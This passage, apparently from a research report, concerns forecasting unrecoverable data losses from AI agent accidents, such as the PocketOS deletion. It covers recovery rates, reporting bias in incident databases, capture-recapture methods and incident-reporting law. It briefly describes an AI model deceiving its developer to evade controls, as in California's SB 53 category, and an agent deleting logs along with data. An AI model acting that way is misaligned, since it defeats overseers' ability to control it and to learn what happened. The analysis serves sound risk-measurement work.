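Neither loss sizes nor margins are enough to forecast severe permanent losses, because the size of a loss doesn't determine whether it is permanent. The PocketOS deletion was a crisis that ended in a restoration, while the wiped personal website was a minor accident that counts as an unrecovered loss.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a method for pricing insurance. The method scores each action an agent takes for irreversibility and, separately, for "blast radius", or how much the action affects. Irreversibility multiplies the rest of the score, so an action that only reads data scores zero no matter how much data it reads. An irreversible action with a small blast radius can still get a low score.

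To forecast permanent losses, we should also measure restored accidents by what they would have cost if nobody had recovered the data. The actual cost of a restored accident comes mainly from the interruption, such as three days of disruption at PocketOS, and leaves out the value of the data, which would be lost in an unrecovered accident. A severity curve fitted to actual costs would therefore describe interruptions rather than permanent losses.

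With sizes measured that way, the forecast still needs a second curve, which shows how q changes with size. Write N for the number of damaging actions, f(s) for the density of sizes and q(s) for the loss probability at size s. Then

expected unrecovered losses above x = N × ∫ₓ^∞ f(s) q(s) ds

If q is the same at every size, it only scales the severity curve down, and the tail exponent of the unrecovered losses is still a. But if q falls with size in proportion to s^(−b), the exponent becomes a + b, and the tail is lighter. If q rises with size, the tail is heavier until q reaches 100%.

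An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose agents make 1,000 damaging deletions, the smallest puts $1,000 at risk, and a is 0.8. Then about four would put more than $1 million at risk. In each row of the table, q is 10% for the smallest deletions.

| How q changes with size | All unrecovered losses | Unrecovered losses above $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Halves with each tenfold increase | 73 | 0.04 |
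| Stays at 10% | 100 | 0.4 |
| Doubles with each tenfold increase, up to 100% | 159 | 3.8 |

The total number of losses barely doubles from the top row to the bottom, but the number of large losses grows a hundredfold. A forecaster with the right exponent and a good estimate of the average q could still be wrong about the number of large losses by a factor of ten in either direction. In the top row, the exponent for unrecovered losses is about 1.1, so the average unrecovered loss is finite, although the average amount at risk is infinite without a cap.

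For agents, q could rise or fall as the potential loss grows. Large companies are more likely to have specialists who test the backups, and a provider may try harder to rescue a customer whose loss is in the news. But large databases cost more to copy, so their owners may keep fewer copies. The actions that put the most at risk may also use the most powerful credentials, which are more likely to give access to the backups.

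Among the six probable agent accidents, the company databases were recovered, but the website and the 48,000 files, which belonged to individual developers, were not fully recovered. This may mean that q falls as size increases, but six cases are too few to establish it, especially if journalists report large restored accidents more readily than small ones.

Drills could show which row of the table is right. For a database worth $1 million, the three rows imply that q is about 1%, 10% and 80%, respectively. Suppose companies ran 30 drills on test copies of databases that size, with the backups also exposed to deletion. There would probably be no permanent losses if q halves with each tenfold increase in value, while we would expect about 3 if it stays constant and 24 if it doubles.

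## Which accidents get reported

Any estimate of q or loss sizes from published accidents depends on the fourth premise, that we know the reporting probability. A collection can miss most accidents and still give the right q if restored accidents and unrecovered losses are equally likely to be included. If they aren't, collecting more accidents in the same way won't correct the estimate.

### How accidents enter the collections

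The AI Incident Database consists of press reports that people submit through a web form and editors review. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in it as of March 2025. Most submitters had sent one report, but a handful had sent hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors. An accident therefore enters the database only if a journalist writes about it and someone, often one of a few people, submits the article.

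The editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the same system often harms different people in nearly the same way, and that the database's editors have proposed cataloguing such repeats as "variants" of a known incident. This suits a database meant to prevent repeats, because one good description of a fault may be enough to warn developers. But forecasters need to know the number of repeats. If 20 users lost data to the same command and the editors recorded one incident with variants, a count of incidents would show one accident instead of 20.

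The OECD's monitor automatically gathers news from its supplier, Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then select the AI incidents and hazards and write a summary of each from three articles. The OECD reports that about 1,000 AI events a day yield around 10 incidents or hazards, although the same page gives an average of 30.

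The software adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. If Railway had taken two weeks to recover PocketOS's data instead of three days, the original entry would probably have left out the recovery. The time limit can't explain why the DataTalks.Club entry omits the recovery, because Grigorev announced it along with the accident. Accidents that no news outlet covers can't enter the monitor. The deletion of production backups that a user described on Railway's support forum is probably one of them.

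The Agent Incident Registry uses more kinds of source. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 channels, including other incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, legal records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. They required each record to have a source they could open and a quotation that establishes the event, and they set aside another 52 leads that lacked such a source. They searched in English, so they may have missed accidents reported only in other languages.

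### What the registry contains

The registry separates harm to a real person or organisation from a demonstration that harm was possible.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse observed in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
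| All | 487 | 184 |

In the registry, 38% of all records involve actual harm. This figure depends mainly on how many vulnerabilities and demonstrations researchers published, because these make up more than half of the records and almost never involve harm.

The 92 failures without an attacker are the closest match to the accidents in this forecast, and only five of them did no harm. By contrast, 82% of reported safety incidents were harmless in a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite. At that rate, the 87 harmful agent failures would come with about 400 harmless ones. Agents may have fewer near misses than hospitals, but more likely, most of their near misses go unpublished. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report safeguards that worked.

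Even 92 is too high a count of the relevant accidents. By the registry's breakdown, 44 of them involve physical machines such as self-driving vehicles, and in another 10 the AI system did not take the action. The remaining 38 are failures in which a generative AI system acted without an attacker, and 34 of those were harmful. The records run from 2022 to early September 2026. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Unless the two definitions differ greatly, the registry is missing many accidents.

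The share of records that involve actual harm also depends heavily on the choice of sources. The registry's main population is the 336 records in which a generative system acted, with or without an attacker. Of these, 81 (24%) involve actual harm. The largest source, a security research website, supplied 75 records, none of which involve harm. Leaving it out raises the share to 31%. Leaving out the ten largest sources, which supplied half of the records, raises it to 40%, because only 8% of their records involve harm.

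We can't estimate q from the registry, because the sources rarely give enough information about reversibility for Kumar and colleagues to analyse it. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources also give no information about whether any safeguard worked. The registry shows that 34 agent accidents did harm, but not how many ended in recovery or which safeguard made recovery possible.

Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates from the registry. They recommend using it to find past cases and to check whether safety tests cover the ways agents have failed. The registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), warns that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

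The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected and how they labelled it. One person made or settled the labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking. But the researchers refused to calculate a failure rate, even though a high one would have benefited their employer.

### How unevenly the news covers incidents

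*RiskNet* describes software that grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents, an average of 4.9 reports each. Nearly 30% of the incidents had only one report, and the most heavily covered one had 151. Since so many incidents were reported only once, many others probably went unreported.

Incidents with a single report matter for q because they have no follow-up. If the only article appeared before the data was recovered, anyone using the collection would record the loss as permanent. The PocketOS accident attracted enough interest that journalists wrote about it again after the recovery, but most accidents don't get that much attention.

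The software somewhat overstates how many incidents have only one report, because it sometimes splits an incident's reports into several groups. In a test on 351 known incidents, it produced 476 groups. It may also undercount reports of the most covered incidents. To find matches for a report, it retrieves the 150 most similar ones by each of two measures, which may be why the largest group has 151. Coverage would still be very uneven after correcting for both errors. But *RiskNet* has no separate label for recovery, so it can't show whether journalists prefer to cover permanent losses.

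### Reasons to publish and reasons to keep quiet

Accidents may go unreported when the damage is undone. Someone who gets a deleted folder back from Dropbox in five minutes has little reason to write about it. This is plausible, especially for accidents recovered by design, but nobody seems to have counted such cases. The registry has few harmless failures, which is indirect evidence because it suggests that more harmful accidents are more likely to become public.

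Accidents could also be more likely to be reported when the data is recovered, because the story is still dramatic and telling it does the victim less harm. Grigorev could describe the mistakes behind the DataTalks.Club deletion without having to tell students that their work was gone. The evidence for this is anecdotal too, and PocketOS doesn't fit it well, because Crane went public while the data still seemed to be lost.

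Publicity may also help a company recover its data, as it may have done for PocketOS. If so, published accidents will end in recovery more often than unpublished ones, even if victims are equally willing to talk whether or not they recover their data. A q estimated from published accidents would then be too low for companies that can't attract attention.

Unrecovered losses can draw attention because they are more serious. The lost season of *The Challenge* made international news within a day, but the loss of a television show would attract journalists whatever the cause. The developer who lost 48,000 files also went public, but somebody later removed the original Reddit post, so a collection of accident reports that relied on it would have lost its evidence.

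The best-supported claim is that fear of legal trouble discourages reporting, though the evidence comes from other industries. Wei and Heim cite several studies in which individuals and companies name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their main reasons for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Manufacturers have used confidential settlements and protective orders to keep product defects from the public. Firms that expect a lawsuit may also deliberately keep fewer records, so even a later investigation might not establish what they lost.

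What companies do is more convincing evidence than what people say they would do. Some US states required companies to disclose data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Wei and Heim describe research finding that companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A rule that exempted accidents after a full recovery could create a similar loophole, because a company that had recovered most of its data could claim to have recovered all of it.

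The effect of embarrassment on reporting is harder to measure. Wei and Heim report that anonymity can reduce people's fear of damage to their reputation, which suggests that this fear keeps some of them from reporting. Richards and colleagues found that after the AI Incident Database began asking developers and users of AI systems for official responses, only 5.8% of new incidents had one. This shows that companies rarely add to the public record, but not why. The claim that insurers keep victims quiet has the least support, because the studies above are about courts and companies. It is still plausible that an insurer would not want a customer to admit fault in public.

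These pressures probably affect companies and individuals differently. A company that permanently loses its customers' data has lawyers to consult and may face claims, while a developer who loses a personal project can complain freely. An individual who recovers the data in minutes may not think it worth mentioning. Estimates of q from published accidents would then be too low for companies and too high for individuals.

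This could also explain why only individual developers lost data for good among the six probable agent accidents, since companies may publicize accidents only when they recover the data. William Baude is an exception because he is an individual who recovered everything, but a law professor's lost syllabus is more newsworthy than most people's lost files.

### Whether a restored deletion must be reported

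Legal reporting duties could reduce these biases, but most of them don't apply to ordinary agent accidents. The table lists each duty's deadline and whether the duty would probably apply to a deletion that somebody later reversed in full.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Would a restored deletion count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if the interruption itself did serious harm |
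| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Only if the interruption itself did serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Almost never |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Probably not |

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 73* applies to serious incidents. If deleted data is restored, the deletion can't count as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but it might still qualify as serious harm to property. The European Commission's draft guidance treats whether property can be restored as one factor, alongside the cost and the effects on people's livelihoods and related operations. A deletion that stopped hundreds of businesses from trading for three days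 could arguably qualify. But the guidance also describes serious damage as damage that leaves property unusable for its purpose, so a provider would have a good argument for not reporting.

That argument would rarely be needed, because most coding agents are probably not high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. An agent that tests software for a car rental business doesn't obviously belong in any of them.

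The AI Act's start dates create another gap. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, most of the Act, including the duty to report, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the sections that determine which systems are high-risk, and what their providers must do, apply only from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until those sections apply, it is unclear who has to report.

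The rules for general-purpose models could cover more agent accidents, because they may apply to the model behind an agent even if the agent is not high-risk. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to property. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

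NIS2, a separate EU cybersecurity law, has a reporting threshold that better suits this forecast. According to the Commission's guidance, operators of essential services must report an incident that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption. They must do so even if they recover from it. If an agent deleted an energy company's database and the company restored it a day later, NIS2 might require a report even though the AI Act would not.

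California's threshold is much higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or injury, one from unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other from a loss of control. A third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage to property. Property can be intangible, so data might count. But if an agent destroyed $2 billion worth of data, the incident would also have to fit one of three scenarios, such as the agent evading its user's control.

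The fourth kind need not cause harm. A developer must report a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some near misses are therefore reportable, although legislators narrowed other categories to events that cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. These reports could help forecast loss of control, but they provide no information about ordinary deletions.

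California will also publish little that a forecaster could use. The public can't request the reports, and the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, aggregated information each year, starting in January 2027. New York's rules begin at the same time, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They also cover "critical safety incidents", a term that suggests most deletions wouldn't be serious enough to report.

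All four rules in the table put the reporting duty on the company that makes the AI system or model. That company may never learn whether the data was recovered. The user and the hosting company do know, as with PocketOS and Railway, but none of these rules requires them to tell anyone unless they also make the system or model.

### Why two million reports don't give a rate

Aviation has a voluntary system for collecting the kinds of reports that the AI collections lack. Since 1975, people in US aviation have sent NASA more than two million reports of near misses and other safety problems through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use them to punish anyone. Wei and Heim credit the system's success to these protections and to the industry's part in the design.

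Even so, Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how often events happen or to establish a stable trend. NASA merges multiple reports of the same event, but nobody knows what share of events people report, or whether that share stays the same. If the regulator punished mistakes more strictly, more pilots might send reports to gain protection, and the count would rise even if flying was no more dangerous.

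A similar system for agents would still be useful. Reports from users who restored their data and users who lost it would let researchers compare the causes of recoverable and unrecoverable accidents, which is the best test of the first premise. The reports would also reveal barriers that failed in unexpected ways. But researchers couldn't calculate q by dividing the number of losses by the number of reports, because users who lost data and users who restored it might not be equally willing to report.

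Such a system might also attract too few reports. NASA runs a version for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines did, because the developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share information about their models. Agent accidents also happen in many industries, so no single group of employers could organise the reporting.

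Reports of AI agent accidents aren't compulsory, unlike the reports nuclear regulators use to calculate incident rates. Hosting companies probably have the most complete records. A company like Railway can count the deletions on its platform whether or not customers complain, and its support staff know which customers asked for their data back. But the company can't always tell whether a deletion was accidental, or whether it was made by an agent or by a person using the same access key.

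## Correcting for what goes unreported

A forecaster who can't find the unreported accidents may still be able to estimate their number. To correct q, the forecaster needs to know how much more or less likely a loss is to become public than a restored accident.

### How reporting changes the odds

Let R be the true number of restored accidents and L the true number of unrecovered losses, with reporting probabilities r_R and r_L. On average, the collection contains r_R × R restored accidents and r_L × L losses. Dividing the losses by the restored accidents gives

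observed odds of loss = true odds of loss × (r_L / r_R)

The odds of loss are the number of losses per restored accident, and q equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. The invented example's 36 restored accidents and 4 losses give observed odds of 1 to 9. The table shows three situations that would produce those records.

| Share of restored accidents in the collection | Share of losses in the collection | True restored accidents | True losses | True q |
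|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 360 | 40 | 10% |
| 20% | 5% | 180 | 80 | 31% |

The 40 records cannot show which row is right. In the middle row, q is correct, but there were 40 losses, not 4. The ratio is therefore enough to estimate q, but forecasting the number of losses requires the reporting probability itself.

Given an estimate of q, the same relation shows how underrepresented losses are in the collection. The earlier barrier calculation put q at about 0.23, which means true odds of about 0.30. The observed odds are 0.11, so if that calculation is right, a loss is a little over a third as likely to be included as a restored accident.

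The shares in the table may be too high. Richards and colleagues write that only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media reach the AI Incident Database.

### Larger losses become public more often

Reporting also distorts the tail exponent a. Suppose losses follow a power law, with the density at size x proportional to x^(−a−1), and the probability of reporting a loss rises in proportion to x^b. The density of published losses is then proportional to the product of the two, which is a power law with exponent a − b and so has a heavier tail than the true distribution.

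If a is 1.5 and b is 0.5, the true chance that a loss exceeds 100 times the threshold is 100^(−1.5), or 0.1%. The published losses have an exponent of 1, which implies a chance of 1%, ten times too high. That exponent also implies an infinite average loss, but the true average is three times the threshold.

The formula stops working where reporting is complete, because no probability can exceed 100%. If 5% of losses at the threshold become public and b is 0.5, reporting reaches 100% at 400 times the threshold. Beyond that size, the published losses have the true exponent of 1.5. The estimate for 100 times the threshold hardly changes, at 0.9%, but extending the fitted curve past 400 times the threshold increasingly exaggerates the risk. The formula also gives an impossible answer if b is as large as a, so in that case reporting must level off at some size.

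The bias could go the other way for agent accidents. If companies settle their largest losses in private, b is negative and the published losses have a lighter tail than the full set of losses.

### Modelling which losses become public

Banks have the same problem with losses from fraud, failed systems and lawsuits. *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003) corrects for it by estimating the size of the losses together with the chance that a loss was made public. The paper uses two commercial databases of losses above $1 million, which the vendors gathered from news reports, court records and company filings.

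They assumed that losses above $1 million follow a power law, and that the chance of a loss of size x becoming public follows an S-shaped curve. In the notation used above, the curve is

r(x) = 1 / (1 + (m/x)^b)

Here m is the size at which half of losses that large become public. For losses much smaller than m, the formula is close to (x/m)^b, and for losses much larger than m, it levels off at 100%. Multiplying r(x) by the density of all losses, and rescaling so the total is 1, gives the density of published losses. The researchers then looked for the values of a, b and m that made the losses in the databases most likely.

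For losses in the United States, a was estimated at about 1.5 in both databases. The estimates of b and m were about 0.8 and $86 million, so a $5 million loss had a 10% chance of publication and a $500 million loss had an 80% chance. The correction lowered the amount that one loss in a hundred exceeded from $300 million in the raw data to a little over $20 million.

The exponent is more stable than the reporting probabilities. With a more flexible formula for loss sizes, the exponent a rose only to about 1.6, but m rose to about $340 million, which would cut the chance of publishing a $5 million loss from 10% to 2%. The researchers had numerical problems with that version and preferred the simpler one. The two databases agree, but this is weaker support than it seems because both draw on similar news sources.

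Well below m, the distribution of published losses depends only on a − b, so a light tail with reporting that favours large losses looks the same as a heavy tail with even reporting. Only the bend in the curve near m distinguishes them, and only about one published loss in 20 was larger than $86 million. The result therefore depends heavily on assuming that the true losses follow a power law.

The model also can't be used to estimate how many losses are missing, because halving every reporting probability would leave the distribution of published loss sizes unchanged. The researchers assumed that reporting approaches 100% for the largest losses. For the yearly number of losses, they relied on conversations with banks, which suggested that a typical large international bank has 50 to 80 losses above $1 million a year.

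No one seems to have published such a model fitted to AI incidents. Fitting one would require loss amounts, which few records contain. Correcting q as well would require separate reporting curves for restored accidents and unrecovered losses.

### Comparing two collections

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch.

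Suppose collection A contains 40 accidents, collection B contains 30, and 12 are in both. B has found 30% of the accidents in A. If it has found the same share of all accidents, its 30 records are 30% of the total, so there were 100:

total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two collections contain 58 different accidents, so if the total is 100, as estimated, 42 are missing from both. A version of the formula for small samples gives a total of 97, with a 95% interval of about 65 to 129.

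The method assumes that accidents in A are no more likely than others to appear in B. This assumption fails when both collections rely on the same news reports. Suppose there were 200 accidents, but journalists covered only 100 of them. If A picks up 40% of the covered accidents and B picks up 30%, independently, they will share about 12, and the estimate will again be 100. It leaves out the 100 unreported accidents because they had no chance of entering either collection. The estimate would also be too low if some accidents were so dramatic that both collections were likely to include them.

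Errors in matching can make the estimate too high. If a researcher failed to recognise three of the 12 shared accidents, perhaps because the articles left out the company's name, the estimate would rise to 133.

Estimating q requires separate estimates of the total number of restored accidents and the total number of losses. The estimate for losses would be very sensitive to how many appear in both A and B. If A had four losses and B had three, the estimated total would be 12 if they shared one loss and six if they shared two.

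Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incident collections, although suitable pairs of collections exist. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists 905 entries in AIAAIC, a collection of AI incidents and controversies, and 657 in the AI Incident Database as of 5 May 2024. The formula would give a total of about 1,500 incidents if the two shared 400, and about 3,000 if they shared 200. Someone would first have to match the entries, which use different data fields, and remove controversies that aren't incidents.

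Kumar and colleagues had similar data in the 115 duplicates they merged while building their registry. They conclude that they can't use these duplicates to estimate how many events nobody disclosed, because their source channels overlap and aren't random samples.

The closest attempt on AI agents deals with individual actions missing from their logs. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system and repeatedly shut down the software that forwarded log records. A separate program kept the true count, 316 to 353 actions per run. When the estimate used two logs affected by the same outage, its 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average.

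Adding a record of the system's final state, which the outage didn't affect, raised this to 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them all as failures would give 269 of 300.

The method can also fail without warning. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost records of actions that weren't visible in the final state a fifth more often than records of other actions. The share of intervals containing the true count fell from 95% to 19%, but the intervals hardly widened. A researcher with only the incident collections couldn't detect the equivalent problem.

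The obvious remedy is a second list of incidents that doesn't depend on the news, such as insurance claims, support tickets or possibly company filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US financial regulator, but it matches them by type of risk. These matches can't be used to count the incidents that appear on both lists, because a match doesn't show that the filing described the incident.

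If no independent list exists, a researcher can assume a range for the dependence between the two collections. In the example, independence implies that 42 accidents are missing from both. If being in A doubles the odds of being in B, the number missing doubles to 84 and the total is 142. If it triples the odds, the total is 184. When Theodoro allowed the odds to rise by up to half in the agent logs, the resulting intervals contained the true count in 271 of 277 runs.

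### Counting every accident in one place

Counting every accident in a closed population avoids the need to model which accidents get publicized. A cloud provider could list every deletion on its platform during one month, ask a random sample of customers which of their deletions were accidents caused by agents, and check 30 days later whether those customers had their data back. A software company could do the same with its developers' logs.

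Restoration requests are easier to count but less complete. They leave out customers who restored the data themselves, which makes q too high, and customers who gave up without asking, which makes q too low. Logs can be incomplete too. Theodoro points out that protection against tampering shows that nobody changed a record, but not that the software recorded every action.

Even a perfect count applies only to the population it covers. A provider that keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours will have a lower q than one that erases them immediately. Researchers could also use such a count to estimate the reporting probabilities. Suppose a provider finds 100 restored accidents and 10 losses, and a public collection contains five of the restored accidents and two of the losses. The estimated reporting probabilities are then 5% and 20%, and other researchers could use them to correct the rest of the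 collection. The estimate for losses would be rough, because two out of ten is compatible with a true probability anywhere from 3% to 56%.

Mengesha and colleagues used providers' figures in a similar way to estimate the number of US conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database. They then combined OpenAI's figures on how often users show signs of suicidal planning, and how often its models respond badly, with estimates of chatbot use, and arrived at about 4 million conversations.

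Some entries describe many conversations at once, so dividing 12 by 4 million would not give a reporting probability. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. Still, it shows that the number of database entries can indicate little about a harm that people mostly experience in private.

### When nobody is left to report

In the extreme case, an event kills everyone who could have reported it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes us underestimate the likelihood of natural disasters that could wipe out humanity, because we can only look back on a past that humanity survived, however common such disasters are.

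In their example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among the histories in which people are still alive, the share with an eruption is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

This is about 9%, and the true 50% is 5.5 times as high. The odds relation applies again here, and multiplying the true odds of 1 to 1 by the 10% chance of survival gives 1 to 10. As the chance of survival approaches zero, the factor by which we underestimate the risk grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can then learn nothing about the risk from history.

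Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the figure of 5.5 answers the wrong question. It describes what survivors should expect to find if they already know the chance of an eruption. But we know the record and want to estimate the chance. Suppose there were n periods and k eruptions, all of which humanity survived. If P is the chance of an eruption in each period and Q is the chance of surviving one, the probability of this record is

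(number of ways to place k eruptions in n periods) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

The last factor is the same for every value of P, so the best-supported value is still k/n, as if no eruption could have been fatal. Survivors see fewer eruptions than expected for a given P, but their long survival is evidence that P is low, and the two effects cancel. The formula for repeated disasters in Ćirković and colleagues' own paper has the same structure, which supports Thomas.

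Thomas's calculation seems right for the simple model, but some disagreement remains. Thomas expects controversy over one step, about how to reason about chances when the outcome affects how many people ever exist. Turchin accepts the anthropic shadow and estimates that in most plausible cases it makes the Earth's expected habitable future 10 to 100 times shorter.

Incident collections are still biased despite Thomas's argument. In one of his examples, a researcher seeks out centenarians and learns little about their diet from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack. Their survival would be good evidence if the researcher had chosen the same people at random in their youth. Incident collections resemble the search for centenarians because they include an accident only after somebody has made it public. Following a fixed group of companies from the start would be like choosing the people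 in their youth.

The anthropic shadow doesn't affect ordinary data loss, because losing a database doesn't prevent anyone from existing. The owner, the hosting company and the customers can still describe what happened, and researchers are still there to count the accident. If a company goes bankrupt after a deletion, its creditors and former employees remain. An agent might delete the logs along with the data, but this only lowers the reporting probability, and researchers could use records kept elsewhere to estimate by how much.

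### Forecasting with a range

A forecaster may know only that losses become public between half and twice as often as restored accidents. The odds relation turns this into a range for q. The table uses the 36 restored accidents and 4 losses, and its last column adds the 95% sampling error from having only 40 records.

| How far the two reporting probabilities could differ, in either direction | Range for q | Range with sampling error |
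|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10% | 2.8% to 24% |
| By a factor of 2 | 5.3% to 18% | 1.4% to 38% |
| By a factor of 4 | 2.7% to 31% | 0.7% to 55% |
| By a factor of 10 | 1.1% to 53% | 0.3% to 76% |

More records of the same kind would shrink the values in the last column towards those in the middle column, but not below them. Kumar and colleagues report a range of this sort for uncertain labels. The agent's role is debatable in 113 of their records. Depending on how they classify these, between 27% and 42% of the cases in which an agent acted involved actual harm.

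Even a wide range for q can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a separate backup is worth its cost if q is above 1%. Leaving sampling error aside, q could be below 1% despite the observed 10% only if losses became public more than 11 times as often as restored accidents. A manager who finds this implausible can buy the backup without a better estimate of q. Knowing only the direction of the bias also helps. If companies hide losses more than recoveries, the observed 10% is a lower bound on q for those companies.

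If 5% to 20% of losses become public, the 4 in the collection imply 20 to 80 losses in total. Restored accidents and their reporting probability again don't affect this estimate. They become useful if drills provide an estimate of q. If q is 10% and the collection contains 10% to 20% of all restored accidents, there were 180 to 360 restored accidents and therefore 20 to 40 losses. A forecaster can use whichever reporting probability is better known.

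Mengesha and colleagues note that changes over time are easier to estimate than levels, because a constant bias cancels out when we compare two years. If the observed odds of loss double and the ratio of the reporting probabilities stays the same, the true odds have doubled too.

That ratio may change. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database is missing a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine and individual incidents attract less coverage. Journalists might lose interest in recoveries first. If the collection captured only 2.5% of restored accidents instead of 5%, but still captured 20% of losses, the same 720 restored accidents and 20 losses would produce 18 records of restored accidents and 4 of losses. The observed q would rise from 10% to 18%, although agents had destroyed no more data than before.

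## What longer tasks do to the rate

Even a complete record of past accidents covers only the tasks people gave agents at the time. The fifth premise, that the future resembles the past, is doubtful because people now give agents longer tasks with less supervision. A longer task gives an agent more chances to delete something, and people may take longer to notice the deletion, which makes recovery less likely.

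### Accidents per action, per run or per hour

The invented example had 40 accidental deletions in a million runs. To apply that rate to another year, a forecaster has to decide whether to measure it per run or by a smaller unit, such as an action, because next year's runs may be longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts and each prompt led to about ten actions, for a total of roughly 40 actions.

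Suppose each of the million runs had 40 actions and took six minutes. In that case, the agents made one accidental deletion per million actions, or 0.4 per thousand hours. Suppose also that next year people start five million runs, each with 400 actions, using a model that works 2.5 times as fast. (Anthropic already sells a mode that speeds up one of its models by that much.) The forecast depends on whether the rate per run, per action or per hour stays the same.

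| Rate that stays the same | Last year's value | Deletions next year | Losses if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions per run | 40 per million runs | 200 | 20 |
| Deletions per hour | 0.4 per thousand hours | 800 | 80 |
| Deletions per action | 1 per million actions | 2,000 | 200 |

Last year's records fit all three rows equally well, because every run in the example had the same length. We would need records of both short and long runs to tell which rate is stable.

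The effect of longer tasks on the accident rate probably depends on what causes the accidents. A user who names the wrong folder in the first prompt makes that mistake once per run, however long the run is. But if an agent can misread a file path every time it deletes something, accidents should grow with the number of actions. Hours are a poor unit for counting deletions, because a faster model or several agents working in parallel fit more actions into each hour. They do matter for recovery, since backups and deleted files expire after a set time.

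A better measure of exposure would count only the actions that delete or overwrite something. The share of Claude Code sessions spent operating software (including deploying, configuring and monitoring it) rose from 14% to 21% over the seven months. If accidental deletions of live data happen mainly in such sessions, exposure to them per session rose by half. The figures leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and which probably includes many of the longest unsupervised runs.

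### Why an irreversible action is not an accident

The largest published sample of agents' actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A Claude model reviewed 998,481 tool calls, or single actions, that customers' agents had made through the company's API. It classified 0.8% as irreversible and 73% as having some human involvement. In 80%, the agent seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because the model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

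The 0.8% counts all irreversible actions, harmful or not, so it isn't an accident rate. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which in most cases the user wanted the agent to do. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, about 27% of sessions with 40 actions would contain at least one, which is clearly more than the share of sessions in which agents ruin something.

Many accidents also involve reversible actions, such as the deletion of William Baude's lecture notes. The 0.8% is not an estimate of q, because nearly all the sampled actions damaged nothing. The model also judged each action from the context it had, which usually wouldn't include a separate backup.

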